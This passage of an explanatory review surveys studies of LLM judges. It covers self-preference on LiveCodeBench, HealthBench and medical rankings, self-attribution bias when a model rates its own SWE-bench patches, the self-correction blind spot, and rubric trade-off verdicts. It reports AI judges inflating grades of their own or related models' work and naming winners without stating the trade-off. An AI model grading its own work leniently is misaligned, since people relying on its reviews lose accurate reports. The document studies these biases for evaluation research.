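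Combining judges also helps show how much of the ratio comes from subtle mistakes. When five judges from different families voted on LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.15 to 4.18. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so most of the remaining excess must come from failures that other models also missed. The ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 1.34 to 0.48 for Llama 4 Maverick. On IFEval, the vote also lowered most of the ratios, but no single reduction was statistically significant.

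On IFEval criteria that every model had failed, the five judges agreed more than chance would predict, so they tended to excuse the same failures, which a vote can't correct. The regression by Pombal and colleagues doesn't support their claim that including accurate judges does the most to reduce the bias. It averages the panel members' separate ratios instead of using the panel's vote, and greater judge accuracy is associated with higher ratios.

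On IFEval, self-preference was also much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria or scored a single answer. More reasoning didn't reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 at high reasoning effort, although its overall accuracy rose from 84% to 92%.

### How far it moves a benchmark score

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, many of which call for judgment. No program can check these, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models as the reference. They compared each judge's scores with the reference scores and subtracted each judge's average deviation, so that general leniency wouldn't count as self-preference.

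Gemma 3 4B, a small model, raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, the largest shift among the twelve judges. GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5, while five judges lowered theirs slightly. Even a shift of 4.6 points could change the order of leading models on a benchmark.

Gemma 3 4B also favoured models from its own family. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B had almost equal reference scores (57.2 and 57.1), but Gemma 3 4B scored the first 8.5 points higher and the second 2.1 points lower. The Llama judges did not show this pattern and were less likely to overlook failures in their own answers than in other models' answers.

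The reference probably masks some self-preference, because models from each judge's own family voted on it. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and the ratio for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from the same company, rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

Self-preference increased most for criteria on the theme of communication, where the odds of an error in the judge's favour rose by a further factor of 6.5, though this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38. The corresponding factors were about 2.2 for emergency referrals, 2.1 for global health and 1.5 for complex responses. The factor was only 1.08 for criteria that describe a fault, where an answer loses points for meeting them. HealthBench also labels each criterion by the quality it measures, such as accuracy, completeness or quality of communication, but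 self-preference did not differ measurably between these labels. It is therefore hard to tell whether the affected criteria share anything beyond their topic.

### Errors on questions the judge can't answer

A model that gets a question wrong often has trouble grading answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the earlier evidence for self-preference doesn't distinguish this difficulty from favouritism. Several studies counted how often a judge voted for its own answer when a rival's answer was better. But a judge that can't tell which answer is better may be guessing, and guessing would pick the worse answer half the time, whoever wrote it.

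Their correction replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer to the same question by another model, and keeps the rival answer the same:

excess = P(judge prefers its own wrong answer to the rival) − P(judge prefers another model's wrong answer to the rival)

If the judge prefers its own wrong answer 50% of the time and the other model's wrong answer 45% of the time, only the 5-percentage-point difference can be self-preference. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is simply wrong, a stronger model or a panel of other models decides which answers are worse than the rival's.

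Roytburg and colleagues applied this to the methods of four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons and mostly models from 2024. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. Of the 54 combinations of judge and task, 28 still showed self-preference significantly above zero, and 21 showed zero or negative self-preference.

| Judge and task | Votes for own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Wrong answers tested |
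|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points | 145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, programming | 25.8% | 10.3 points | 45 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

Small and large judges differ clearly, which the average of 10.4% does not show. For Qwen2.5-72B, 31% to 40% of the original figure remained, while negative results for other judges lower the average. The Qwen2.5-72B results come from only 20 to 50 wrong answers per task, because larger models make fewer mistakes. When they do make mistakes, larger models seem to favour their own answers more than smaller models do.

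The other model's wrong answer may be more obviously wrong than the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by keeping only cases in which both models gave the same wrong answer, and got similar results with more uncertainty. If the remaining excess arose only because judges believed their own wrong answers, they should have favoured the same answers equally when another model gave them.

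Pombal and colleagues' ratio already includes a comparison with other models' failures, so the simplest form of the objection doesn't apply. But the models didn't all fail the same criteria, so the closest match to Roytburg's correction is the comparison limited to criteria that both models failed. In that comparison, GPT-5 still favoured itself on both LiveCodeBench and HealthBench.

### Eight judges of medical answers

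The judges that Ansari and colleagues tested are much newer. They used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Every model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The main measure keeps the answer fixed:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

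Rank 1 is best, so a positive bias means a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The bias averaged 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. It ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Opus's bias was 0.97, but that is close to the maximum possible for an answer the other judges already ranked second.

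The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. To see whether this rubric caused the bias, Ansari and colleagues had the judges rank the answers to 100 questions without the rubric. The average bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as before. This isn't a strong test of how rubrics affect bias, because the rankings didn't have to follow the scores even in the main experiment.

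In 200 simulated patient consultations, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judge saw.

Two judges from the same family also ranked that family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say this average can't separate self-preference from family preference, because it includes each model's ranking of its own answers. Both can be estimated by combining it with the published average for self-preference, 1.22 places. Suppose a model ranks its own answer s places higher, and its relative's answer f places higher, than judges from other families do. Then (s + f) / 2 = 1.27. The measure of self-preference gives s − f/7 = 1.22, because the relative is one of the seven other judges. Therefore s ≈ 1.39 and f ≈ 1.16, so on average the judges favoured their relative's answers nearly as much as their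 own.

Other studies have also found family preference, though not always in the same families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. Awuni and colleagues found a bias of 3.4 to 8.4 points in all four families they tested, including Llama. They counted a pair as a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the answers, which happened in 55.4% of pairs, so their figures may understate the bias in the judges' clearer preferences.

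A bias of this size can change which model wins. When Awuni and colleagues included a judge from one candidate's model family on the panel, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel with judges from all four families. A developer who ranks models from several companies should therefore avoid a judge related to only some of them.

### Exam answers with an official key

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no self-preference. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded one another's answers. Luna judges gave Luna answers an average of 0.874 of full marks and Sonnet answers 0.886. Sonnet judges gave them 0.861 and 0.864, respectively. Both families' judges scored Sonnet answers slightly higher, although Lin describes each family as slightly kinder to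 the other. On the same answers, judges from the family that wrote them gave about 0.005 less on average than judges from the other family, a difference that is effectively zero.

The contrast with the medical study is smaller than it looks, because one study used ranks and the other used marks. A ranking without ties turns even a slight preference between two similar answers into a full place. In Ansari and colleagues' rubric scores, averaged over the eight judges, a model scored its own answers 0.17 points higher than the others did on the five-point scale. That gap is about 3% of the scale, whereas 1.22 places is 17% of the possible range of ranks. Lin's 24 questions and two families might be too few to detect a bias of 3%.

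The judges also had different information. Most of Lin's questions came with an official answer that the judge could compare each response with. The medical judges had five broad qualities to consider and no reference answer, so they had to work out what a good answer would contain. A model judging its own answer this way is likely to miss the same things it missed when writing it.

Lin's other experiments support this explanation. On twelve of the questions, removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer did not measurably change how closely the judges agreed. Removing the official answer as well cut their intraclass correlation from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. So if the rubric prevented self-preference, it was probably because it included the official answer, not because its criteria were detailed. Measuring self-preference without the official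 answer would test this directly, but Lin doesn't report that measurement.

This also helps explain why objective criteria didn't protect the judges that Pombal and colleagues tested. Whether a program passes a test is an objective fact, but a judge that only reads the program has to work out what the program does. A judge that is given an official answer has much less to work out.

### Taste, familiarity or recognition

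A judge has a double standard if it would grade the same text differently depending on who it thinks wrote it. A judge can favour its own answers without having a double standard, and there are three main explanations for why it might.

Shared taste is the simplest explanation. A model that favors caution will write cautious answers and reward caution in everyone's, so its own answers score well even though it applies the same standard to all answers. This could account for all of the rank bias in the medical study, which shows only that judges differ in ways that suit their own answers. It also fits the strong preference for a related model's answers, because models from one company often have similar training. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their check by physicians, and without one, nobody can say whether GPT-5.6 Sol's taste in medical answers is better or worse than that of the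 other judges.

Taste is a poorer explanation for errors on objective criteria, since an answer either contains a comma or doesn't. Taste also had no overall effect in one study where it should have mattered. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models each choose 20 of 200 ready-made sentences as material for a story, then grade all the selections without being told which model had made each one. The models' tastes differed enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Yet the average self-preference was only 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Individual judges differed widely,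 so some may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down.

Another explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to every word of a text, and its own writing usually gets higher probabilities than other writing does. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this causes self-preference. According to Ansari and colleagues' summary of that work, judges rated predictable texts more highly than people did. Awuni and colleagues found that, on average, judges gave word fragments in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave fragments in other families' answers. Taking predictability into account reduced the family effect in their statistical model by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the effect, because predictable text may also have other qualities that judges rate highly.

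Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference. Among the texts most predictable to the judges, Pombal and colleagues still measured a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, though only 1.03 on HealthBench. A judge that rewards predictable text is using a bad standard, because nobody asked it to grade predictability, but it isn't using a double standard if it gives other models the same credit for equally predictable text.

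A judge would be applying a double standard if it favoured answers because it recognised them as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models to recognise their own summaries and found that self-preference rose in proportion to this ability. Pombal and colleagues found a similar link when they asked nine judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that judges correctly claimed as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. However, the causation may run the other way, with judges claiming answers because they rate them highly. And when Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction to the summarisation tasks from the 2024 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own.

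The cleanest way to test for a double standard is to change only what the judge is told about the author. Chae and colleagues did this with selections that each judge had scored about equally. Labelling a selection as the judge's own, instead of another language model's, raised its score by 0.43 points out of seven, and the actual author made no difference. Six of the ten judges gave selections higher scores when they were labelled as the judge's own, and lower scores when they were labelled as another model's, than when they had no label. The effect was weaker for research proposals, whose overall scores rose by about 0.2 points out of ten while their feasibility scores fell by 0.12.

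Ansari and colleagues got a different result when they showed judges the name of the model behind each medical answer. The average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. One possible reason is that a model doesn't always recognise its own name, so the label "GPT-5.6 Terra" may be much less informative than "your own". The names were also accurate, so they added nothing when the judge had already recognised an answer. Most of the bias in the medical rankings was present without any labels, so hiding the models' names would do little to remove it.

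## Asking a model to judge what it has just written

A label is one sign of who wrote a text, and the chat turn it appears in is another. The same text can appear in the user's turn or the model's. Code that a user pastes in for grading looks like somebody else's, whereas code the model has just written is in its own turn when the user asks whether it is right. Asking this kind of follow-up question is a tempting way to have a coding assistant review its work, because it is easy to build and avoids processing the material again.

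Asking a model to judge what it has just written also allows a cleaner test of a double standard. A tester can keep the author, the judge and the text the same and change only where the text appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They use the term for a model's tendency to rate the same text higher when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier output. Differences in quality or taste can explain why a model prefers its own writing to another author's, but not why it rates the same text differently.

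### One patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues used SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems reported in real software projects, and kept only those that an older Llama model had failed to solve. A model wrote a patch for each problem, and the benchmark's tests checked whether it worked. The same model then rated the patch on a ten-point scale, where 9 or 10 meant it should pass every test.

The model rated each patch in three settings. In the fresh-context setting, the user presented the patch as a proposed fix in a new conversation. In the later-turn setting, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user asked for a rating of "the above patch". In the same-turn setting, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

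The AUROC for separating working patches from broken ones was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. In 100 pairs of one working and one broken patch, the judge would score the broken patch higher in about one pair in a fresh context and about eleven in the same turn.

The AUROC dropped because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. An equal rise for all patches wouldn't have affected it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working patch gets 8 in a fresh context and a broken one gets 4, and that rating them in the same turn raises these to 9 and 7. A developer who accepts everything rated 7 or above would now accept both. The scale may explain part of the difference, since a patch already rated 8 or 9 has little room to rise, but the developer loses the same information either way.

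An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a judge that only reads the code; the rubrics that Gerek and colleagues tested on patches reached 0.82 to 0.84. The broken patches in this sample were probably easy to recognise, so the drop could be larger or smaller for subtler faults.

Where the patch appeared mattered much less if another model had written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. Khullar and colleagues also had models rate one another's patches, and the ratings rose most when the judge and the author were the same model. This rules out the explanation that ratings rise only because a follow-up question sounds less demanding than a request to review a proposed fix. If that were the cause, ratings would rise whoever had written the patch. The bias in this experiment seems to require both a patch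 that the model really wrote and a conversation that presents it as the model's own.

The bias is easy to miss because developers often test a judge on a fixed set of answers by people or other models. A judge that rates work in a later turn could do as well on such a set as one that rates it in a fresh context, but do worse when rating its own output.

Telling the model that it was the author had little effect. In another coding task, Khullar and colleagues showed the judge work in a fresh context and told it that it had written the work, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. The ratings were similar in all three cases, and far from those the judge gave when the work was in its own turn. Chae and colleagues found that such labels had an effect, but they used selections of story material that the judge had scored about equally. A label can probably influence a choice between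 similar options on a matter of taste more easily than a rating of faulty code. In any case, removing the word "your" from a follow-up question is unlikely to remove the bias.

The bias also persisted in reasoning models, and changing how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before giving a rating had no consistent effect.

A similar pattern appeared with multiple-choice questions. The models rated every option, chose one, and then rated all the options again. They tended to raise the rating of the option they had chosen.

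These results come from short exchanges with models released in 2024 and 2025. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long working sessions, in which a model may write thousands of lines before anyone asks for a review.

### The self-correction blind spot

A judge has to notice a mistake before it can mark an answer down for it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct a mistake without being asked for a grade. The same mistake appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

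blind spot = 1 − (share of mistakes corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of the mistakes in the user's message and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75% (1 − 20/80). Dividing by the share corrected in the user's message accounts for mistakes that the model can't fix.

Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning on three sets of problems. The simplest set had questions such as "What is 1 + 1?" with the answer 3. For the school mathematics problems, a language model had inserted one mistake into a correct solution. The last set had harder mathematics with more realistic mistakes. These are the average shares that the models corrected:

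| | Problems | Mistake in the user's message | Mistake in the model's reply | Mistake in the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, but models varied widely. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the mistakes in its own reply and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model that Tsui tested separately, had blind spots of 57%, 33% and 34% on the three sets.

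Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the blind spot. The models could therefore correct most of these mistakes but didn't check for them unprompted, which is different from applying a lower standard to their own work. A request for a grade already prompts a model to check, so the 64.5% figure is weak evidence of how lenient its grades would be.

Tsui traces the problem to training data, which contains few examples of writers making a mistake and then correcting it. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included self-correction cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had a small blind spot or none. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected 91.6% of the school mathematics mistakes in its own reply and 88.9% of those in the user's message.

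This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-attribution bias, but the two results may draw on different skills. A reasoning model that continues a half-finished solution tries a step, finds a problem and goes back, as its training rewarded it for doing. That skill may not carry over to rating a finished patch.

Authorship also plays a different role in the two studies. The models in Tsui's main experiment hadn't written the mistakes, but whether they corrected them depended heavily on whose turn the mistakes appeared in. Tsui found more direct evidence for this in two small models by identifying a direction in their activations that tracks whether a mistake is in the user's turn or the model's own. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations along this direction, with the text unchanged, raised its correction rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. A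 random shift of the same size left the rate at 1.9%, while putting the mistake in the user's message raised it to 65.2%. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

### Writing to a specification and then checking it

Even in a fresh context, a model may apply a criterion differently as a judge than as a writer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured this as generator-evaluator consistency, which is how often a model, acting as judge, agrees that its own output has the requested property.

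Each test starts with a benchmark question. The model names the concept the question depends on, such as Bayes' rule. One prompt then asks the model for an output with a certain property, and a separate prompt asks the model about that output. The separate prompt doesn't tell the model that it wrote the output, so self-attribution bias shouldn't have much effect. The test needs no answer key for the new output, although Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded multiple-choice questions that the model first got wrong.

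In an example from the prompt for one of the tests, the original question is "What is 3 + 5?", with the options 8, 9, 10 and 11. The model has to change the question so that none of these is right, for example to "What is 3 + 15?", and add the option "None of the above". The model then answers its new question, and it is consistent if it picks "None of the above".

A model that guessed among five options would pick the right one 20% of the time, so Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for chance:

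corrected score = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "None of the above" 77% of the time, so its corrected score is (0.77 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.71. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which means it picked that option only about 30% of the time. Chance is 50% on a yes-or-no test, but a score of 0 always means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

A low score doesn't show which step went wrong. The model may have answered its new question incorrectly, or it may have rewritten the question badly and left one of the old options correct, in which case it was right to choose that option. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked whether some outputs followed the prompt's format, but they deliberately did not check whether the content was correct.

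The full suite has twelve tests in three families:

| Family | Number of tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed multiple-choice questions | 2 | Make "None of the above" correct, then answer the question |
| Explanations | 4 | Give a correct answer with a flawed explanation, then judge whether the explanation is flawed |
| Examples and properties | 6 | Give an example of a concept and list attributes it has, then judge whether it has them all |

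Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 3,951 instances of these tests, covering ten models and 491 concepts. The results were fairly repeatable. When they ran 200 instances five times each, an average of 92.3% of an instance's runs matched its most common result.

Average corrected scores on the yes-or-no tests ranged from −0.08 to 0.91. The lowest was for incomplete explanations, where the prompt told the models to give a correct answer but leave a key step out of the explanation. When asked later, the models agreed that the explanation was incomplete only 46% of the time.

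A model can be right to disagree with its own output. In one case, Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line at a soccer stadium and listed attributes such as "frequently observed". It then denied that the example had all of them. The test counts this as inconsistent, but a careful judge could reject that list.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results also look more like strictness than a changing standard. After being prompted for a list of true attributes, Sonnet agreed only 39% of the time that they all applied. After being prompted for a list with at least one false attribute, it agreed every time that the list contained one. A single strict standard for whether a list is true would produce both results.

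### Do more consistent models make more mistakes?

Developers might reasonably prefer a model with high generator-evaluator consistency for work it must review itself. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether such models are also more reliable, using 215 mistakes that clinicians had confirmed in medical conversations with AI systems. They recorded which mistakes each model repeated when it faced a similar patient.

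In one example, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks whether it is really anxiety. The model discusses anxiety at length and recommends emergency care only if certain symptoms appear. Clinicians counted this as a mistake because the urgent safety advice should have come first.

Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as seizures and triage, and fitted this model to each combination of language model and concept:

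expected share of mistakes repeated = logistic(β₀ + β₁ × accuracy + β₂ × consistency)

The logistic function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Accuracy is the model's score on medical exam questions about the concept, and consistency is its average corrected score on the twelve tests. The estimate for β₂ was 1.116, so more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. A rise of one standard deviation in consistency, 0.21 in this sample, multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.26, which would take a model from repeating 50% of the mistakes to repeating about 56%.

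The more consistent models were also more prone to known mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want models to be consistent. The p-value for the

 association was 0.036 after two-way clustering, which allows for related results from the same model or about the same concept.

The evidence for this is weaker than the p-value of 0.036 suggests, mainly because there are so few models. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models for consistency but dropped Gemini 3 Pro from the medical analysis after its maker withdrew access. That seems to leave nine, which fits the 440 combinations of model and concept that they analysed. The p-value comes from a normal distribution, which makes it too small with so few models. A common correction uses a t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of models minus one, and gives a p-value of about 0.07.

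The link also disappeared when Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed each model its own overall rate of mistakes. The coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so a model was not measurably more likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts it handled more consistently. Other differences between models, such as answer length or how they were trained to talk to patients, could produce the link seen across models.

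Much of the result depends on the test of incomplete explanations. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer significant (p = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that this test resembles a common mistake in triage, where a model gives broadly sensible advice but leaves out a crucial warning. But a model scores well on the test by recognising that something is missing. If the resemblance explained the result, models that scored well should have left out fewer warnings, and the link would be in the opposite direction.

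A habit of saying yes is a more plausible explanation. In all ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" counts as consistent, even when the question is whether an example is invalid or an explanation is flawed. A model that answered "yes" to everything and guessed on the two multiple-choice tests would have an expected average of 10/12, or 0.83. The actual average in the medical sample was 0.66. The correction for chance doesn't remove this problem, because it assumes that a model with no understanding says yes half the time.

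The same tendency to agree could make a model go along with a patient who suggests that chest tightness is anxiety. This would link consistency to mistakes even if neither caused the other. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from this tendency. A better test would ask each question in both directions, as Dong and colleagues did, so that "no" is the consistent answer half the time.

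The link could also arise more simply. Suppose two models each write a faulty example of a concept. One then rejects its example as faulty, while the other accepts its own. The test counts the first model as inconsistent and the second as consistent. So among models that write equally well, those that are better at detecting mistakes can score lower.

Generator-evaluator consistency can still be useful. A low score is a good reason to look at the outputs and find out whether the writing or the judging went wrong. But a high score isn't evidence of accuracy, for the same reason that stability isn't, and there is little evidence that a high score is a warning sign.

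### What a fresh context can repair

A developer can avoid the setting that produces self-attribution bias by copying the work into a new conversation and asking the model to grade it there. This is easy, but it only helps with mistakes the model can recognise.

Tsui also tested this with mistakes that three small models had made themselves. When these were presented as somebody else's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of problem. Models could fix most of the planted mistakes once they appeared in the user's message. A model's own mistakes are harder to fix because they often come from something it doesn't know, and it still doesn't know it in a new conversation. The three models have seven or eight billion parameters, so a current large model would probably recognise more of its own mistakes.

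A fresh context made little measurable difference in a more realistic review task. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real:

| Review | Errors found | Reported errors that were real | F1 |
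|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The review in a fresh session did not score significantly higher than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). It found slightly fewer errors but raised fewer false alarms. It did score clearly higher than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), so a developer who wants another review is probably better off running it in a new session.

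This is a small study with poor records. Song excluded one of the three same-session runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been real model output. Including that run would have made the advantage of a fresh session significant (p = 0.043). The study may understate the benefit of a fresh session, because the errors were planted and self-attribution bias seems to be strongest for a model's own work.

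A new conversation doesn't change the model's taste either. The medical judges that Ansari and colleagues tested favoured their own answers even though they couldn't see who had written them. Traces of the writing process may also remain in the text. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a model invent a list of city names and then had models compare the names in pairs. A name's position in the original list was related to how often it won.

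A second review by a different model can help catch errors that the model that wrote the text keeps missing. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up with the same 150 errors, compared pairs of reviews. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Opus and one by another model found 56.7% (p = 0.006). The errors found also overlapped more between two sessions of the same model (52.2%) than between sessions of different models (37% to 46%).

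It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the second model being different and how much from it being good at reviewing. The mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. Reviews by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than those by Opus. Another model may also share the writer's gaps in knowledge. To catch the remaining mistakes, the judge needs information the writer didn't have, such as the results of running the code or an official answer.

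## Checking whether the verdict follows from the stated criteria

A judge can also lack information that no test run or official answer provides, such as how much weight each criterion should get. A rubric may omit these weights even when they decide which of two answers wins, as they did for the emails about a late delivery. If the judge picks a winner anyway, the verdict depends on a trade-off that the rubric doesn't specify.

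Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A mentions walking, which is free, and the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria and permits both of the weightings below, along with anything between them:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
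|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Weighted score, A to B** | | | **0.70 to 0.30** | **0.30 to 0.70** |

Pan and colleagues count a verdict as supported only if every permitted weighting favours the same answer. To check this, they compute the gap between the two scores:

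gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ is A's score minus B's on the first criterion, and the weights add up to 1. A is the supported winner if the weighted gap is above zero under every permitted weighting, and B is the supported winner if it is always below zero. In the travel example the gap runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither answer is supported. If the rubric also required the first two criteria to make up at least 60% of the total weight, the gap would run from +0.20 to +0.40 and A would be the supported winner.

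A rubric that allows any positive weights can support a winner only when one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the answers differ in any other way, the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner in such a case without declaring the trade-off. The term describes the verdict and doesn't imply anything about what happens inside the model.

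### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test whether judges withhold a verdict when the criteria conflict. It has 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks such as sums and unit conversions. Each answer passes or fails on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In 1,345 of the pairs the criteria conflict. In the rest, one answer is at least as good as the other on every criterion.

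In the main test the judges never read the answers. They received a list stating, for each criterion, whether A alone passed, B alone passed or the two were the same. The prompt told them to report a conflict as undecided, and it explicitly banned made-up weights, priorities and majority votes. A judge therefore had only to apply a rule to five entries. Six open models with reasoning switched off did so perfectly when there was no conflict. These are their results on the 1,345 conflicts:

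| Judge | Named a winner | Named the same winner after A and B swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 |

All 577 choices in the last column went to the answer that won on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned deciding by majority vote. When each answer won on the same number of criteria, no judge made a stable choice. Counting criteria weights them equally, so these judges defaulted to a weighting under which a heading and a friendly closing can outweigh naming the right capital of France.

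But the 577 stable choices are only about a quarter of the 2,233 winners the judges named in the original order. Position explains much of the rest. GLM-4-9B chose by position on 766 pairs. Mistral-Small-24B seems to have combined position with the majority rule, since it named the majority winner only when that answer came first. So the majority rule describes what these models did when they had a stable preference, but they often had none.

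### What reasoning can't supply

Reasoning almost eliminated these violations. Pan and colleagues turned it on in three models and tested every possible combination of results on five criteria. The models named a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments where the results conflicted. They also judged every case without a conflict correctly, so they weren't deferring every time.

That test still supplied the criterion scores and the rule. Pan and colleagues next gave judges the text of the answers, using 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1-sol named no winner in any of the 400 cases. When the prompt didn't specify a trade-off, it named a winner in 176 cases, and in 119 of those (29.8% of the 400) it didn't state what trade-off it had used. Its own criterion scores showed a conflict in all 400 cases, so it hadn't overlooked the conflicts.

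The 29.8% may overstate the problem in ordinary use. The prompt's output format changed along with the rule, and 52 of the 119 replies contained only scores and a verdict. Asking for a reason might have produced the missing statement. On real chatbot answers from MultiPref, a dataset of human ratings, GPT-6.1-sol could explain its verdicts. It named a winner in 36 cases where it had reported a conflict, and it stated the trade-off in 29 of them.

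Better reasoning helps a judge apply a rule, but it can't settle a trade-off that the rubric leaves open. In the travel example, both weightings fit the rubric, so a judge can't deduce either one from the rubric and the scores. A judge can guess from the question that the user probably wants a quick recommendation. That guess may be good, but it is an added premise, and nobody can check it unless the judge states it.

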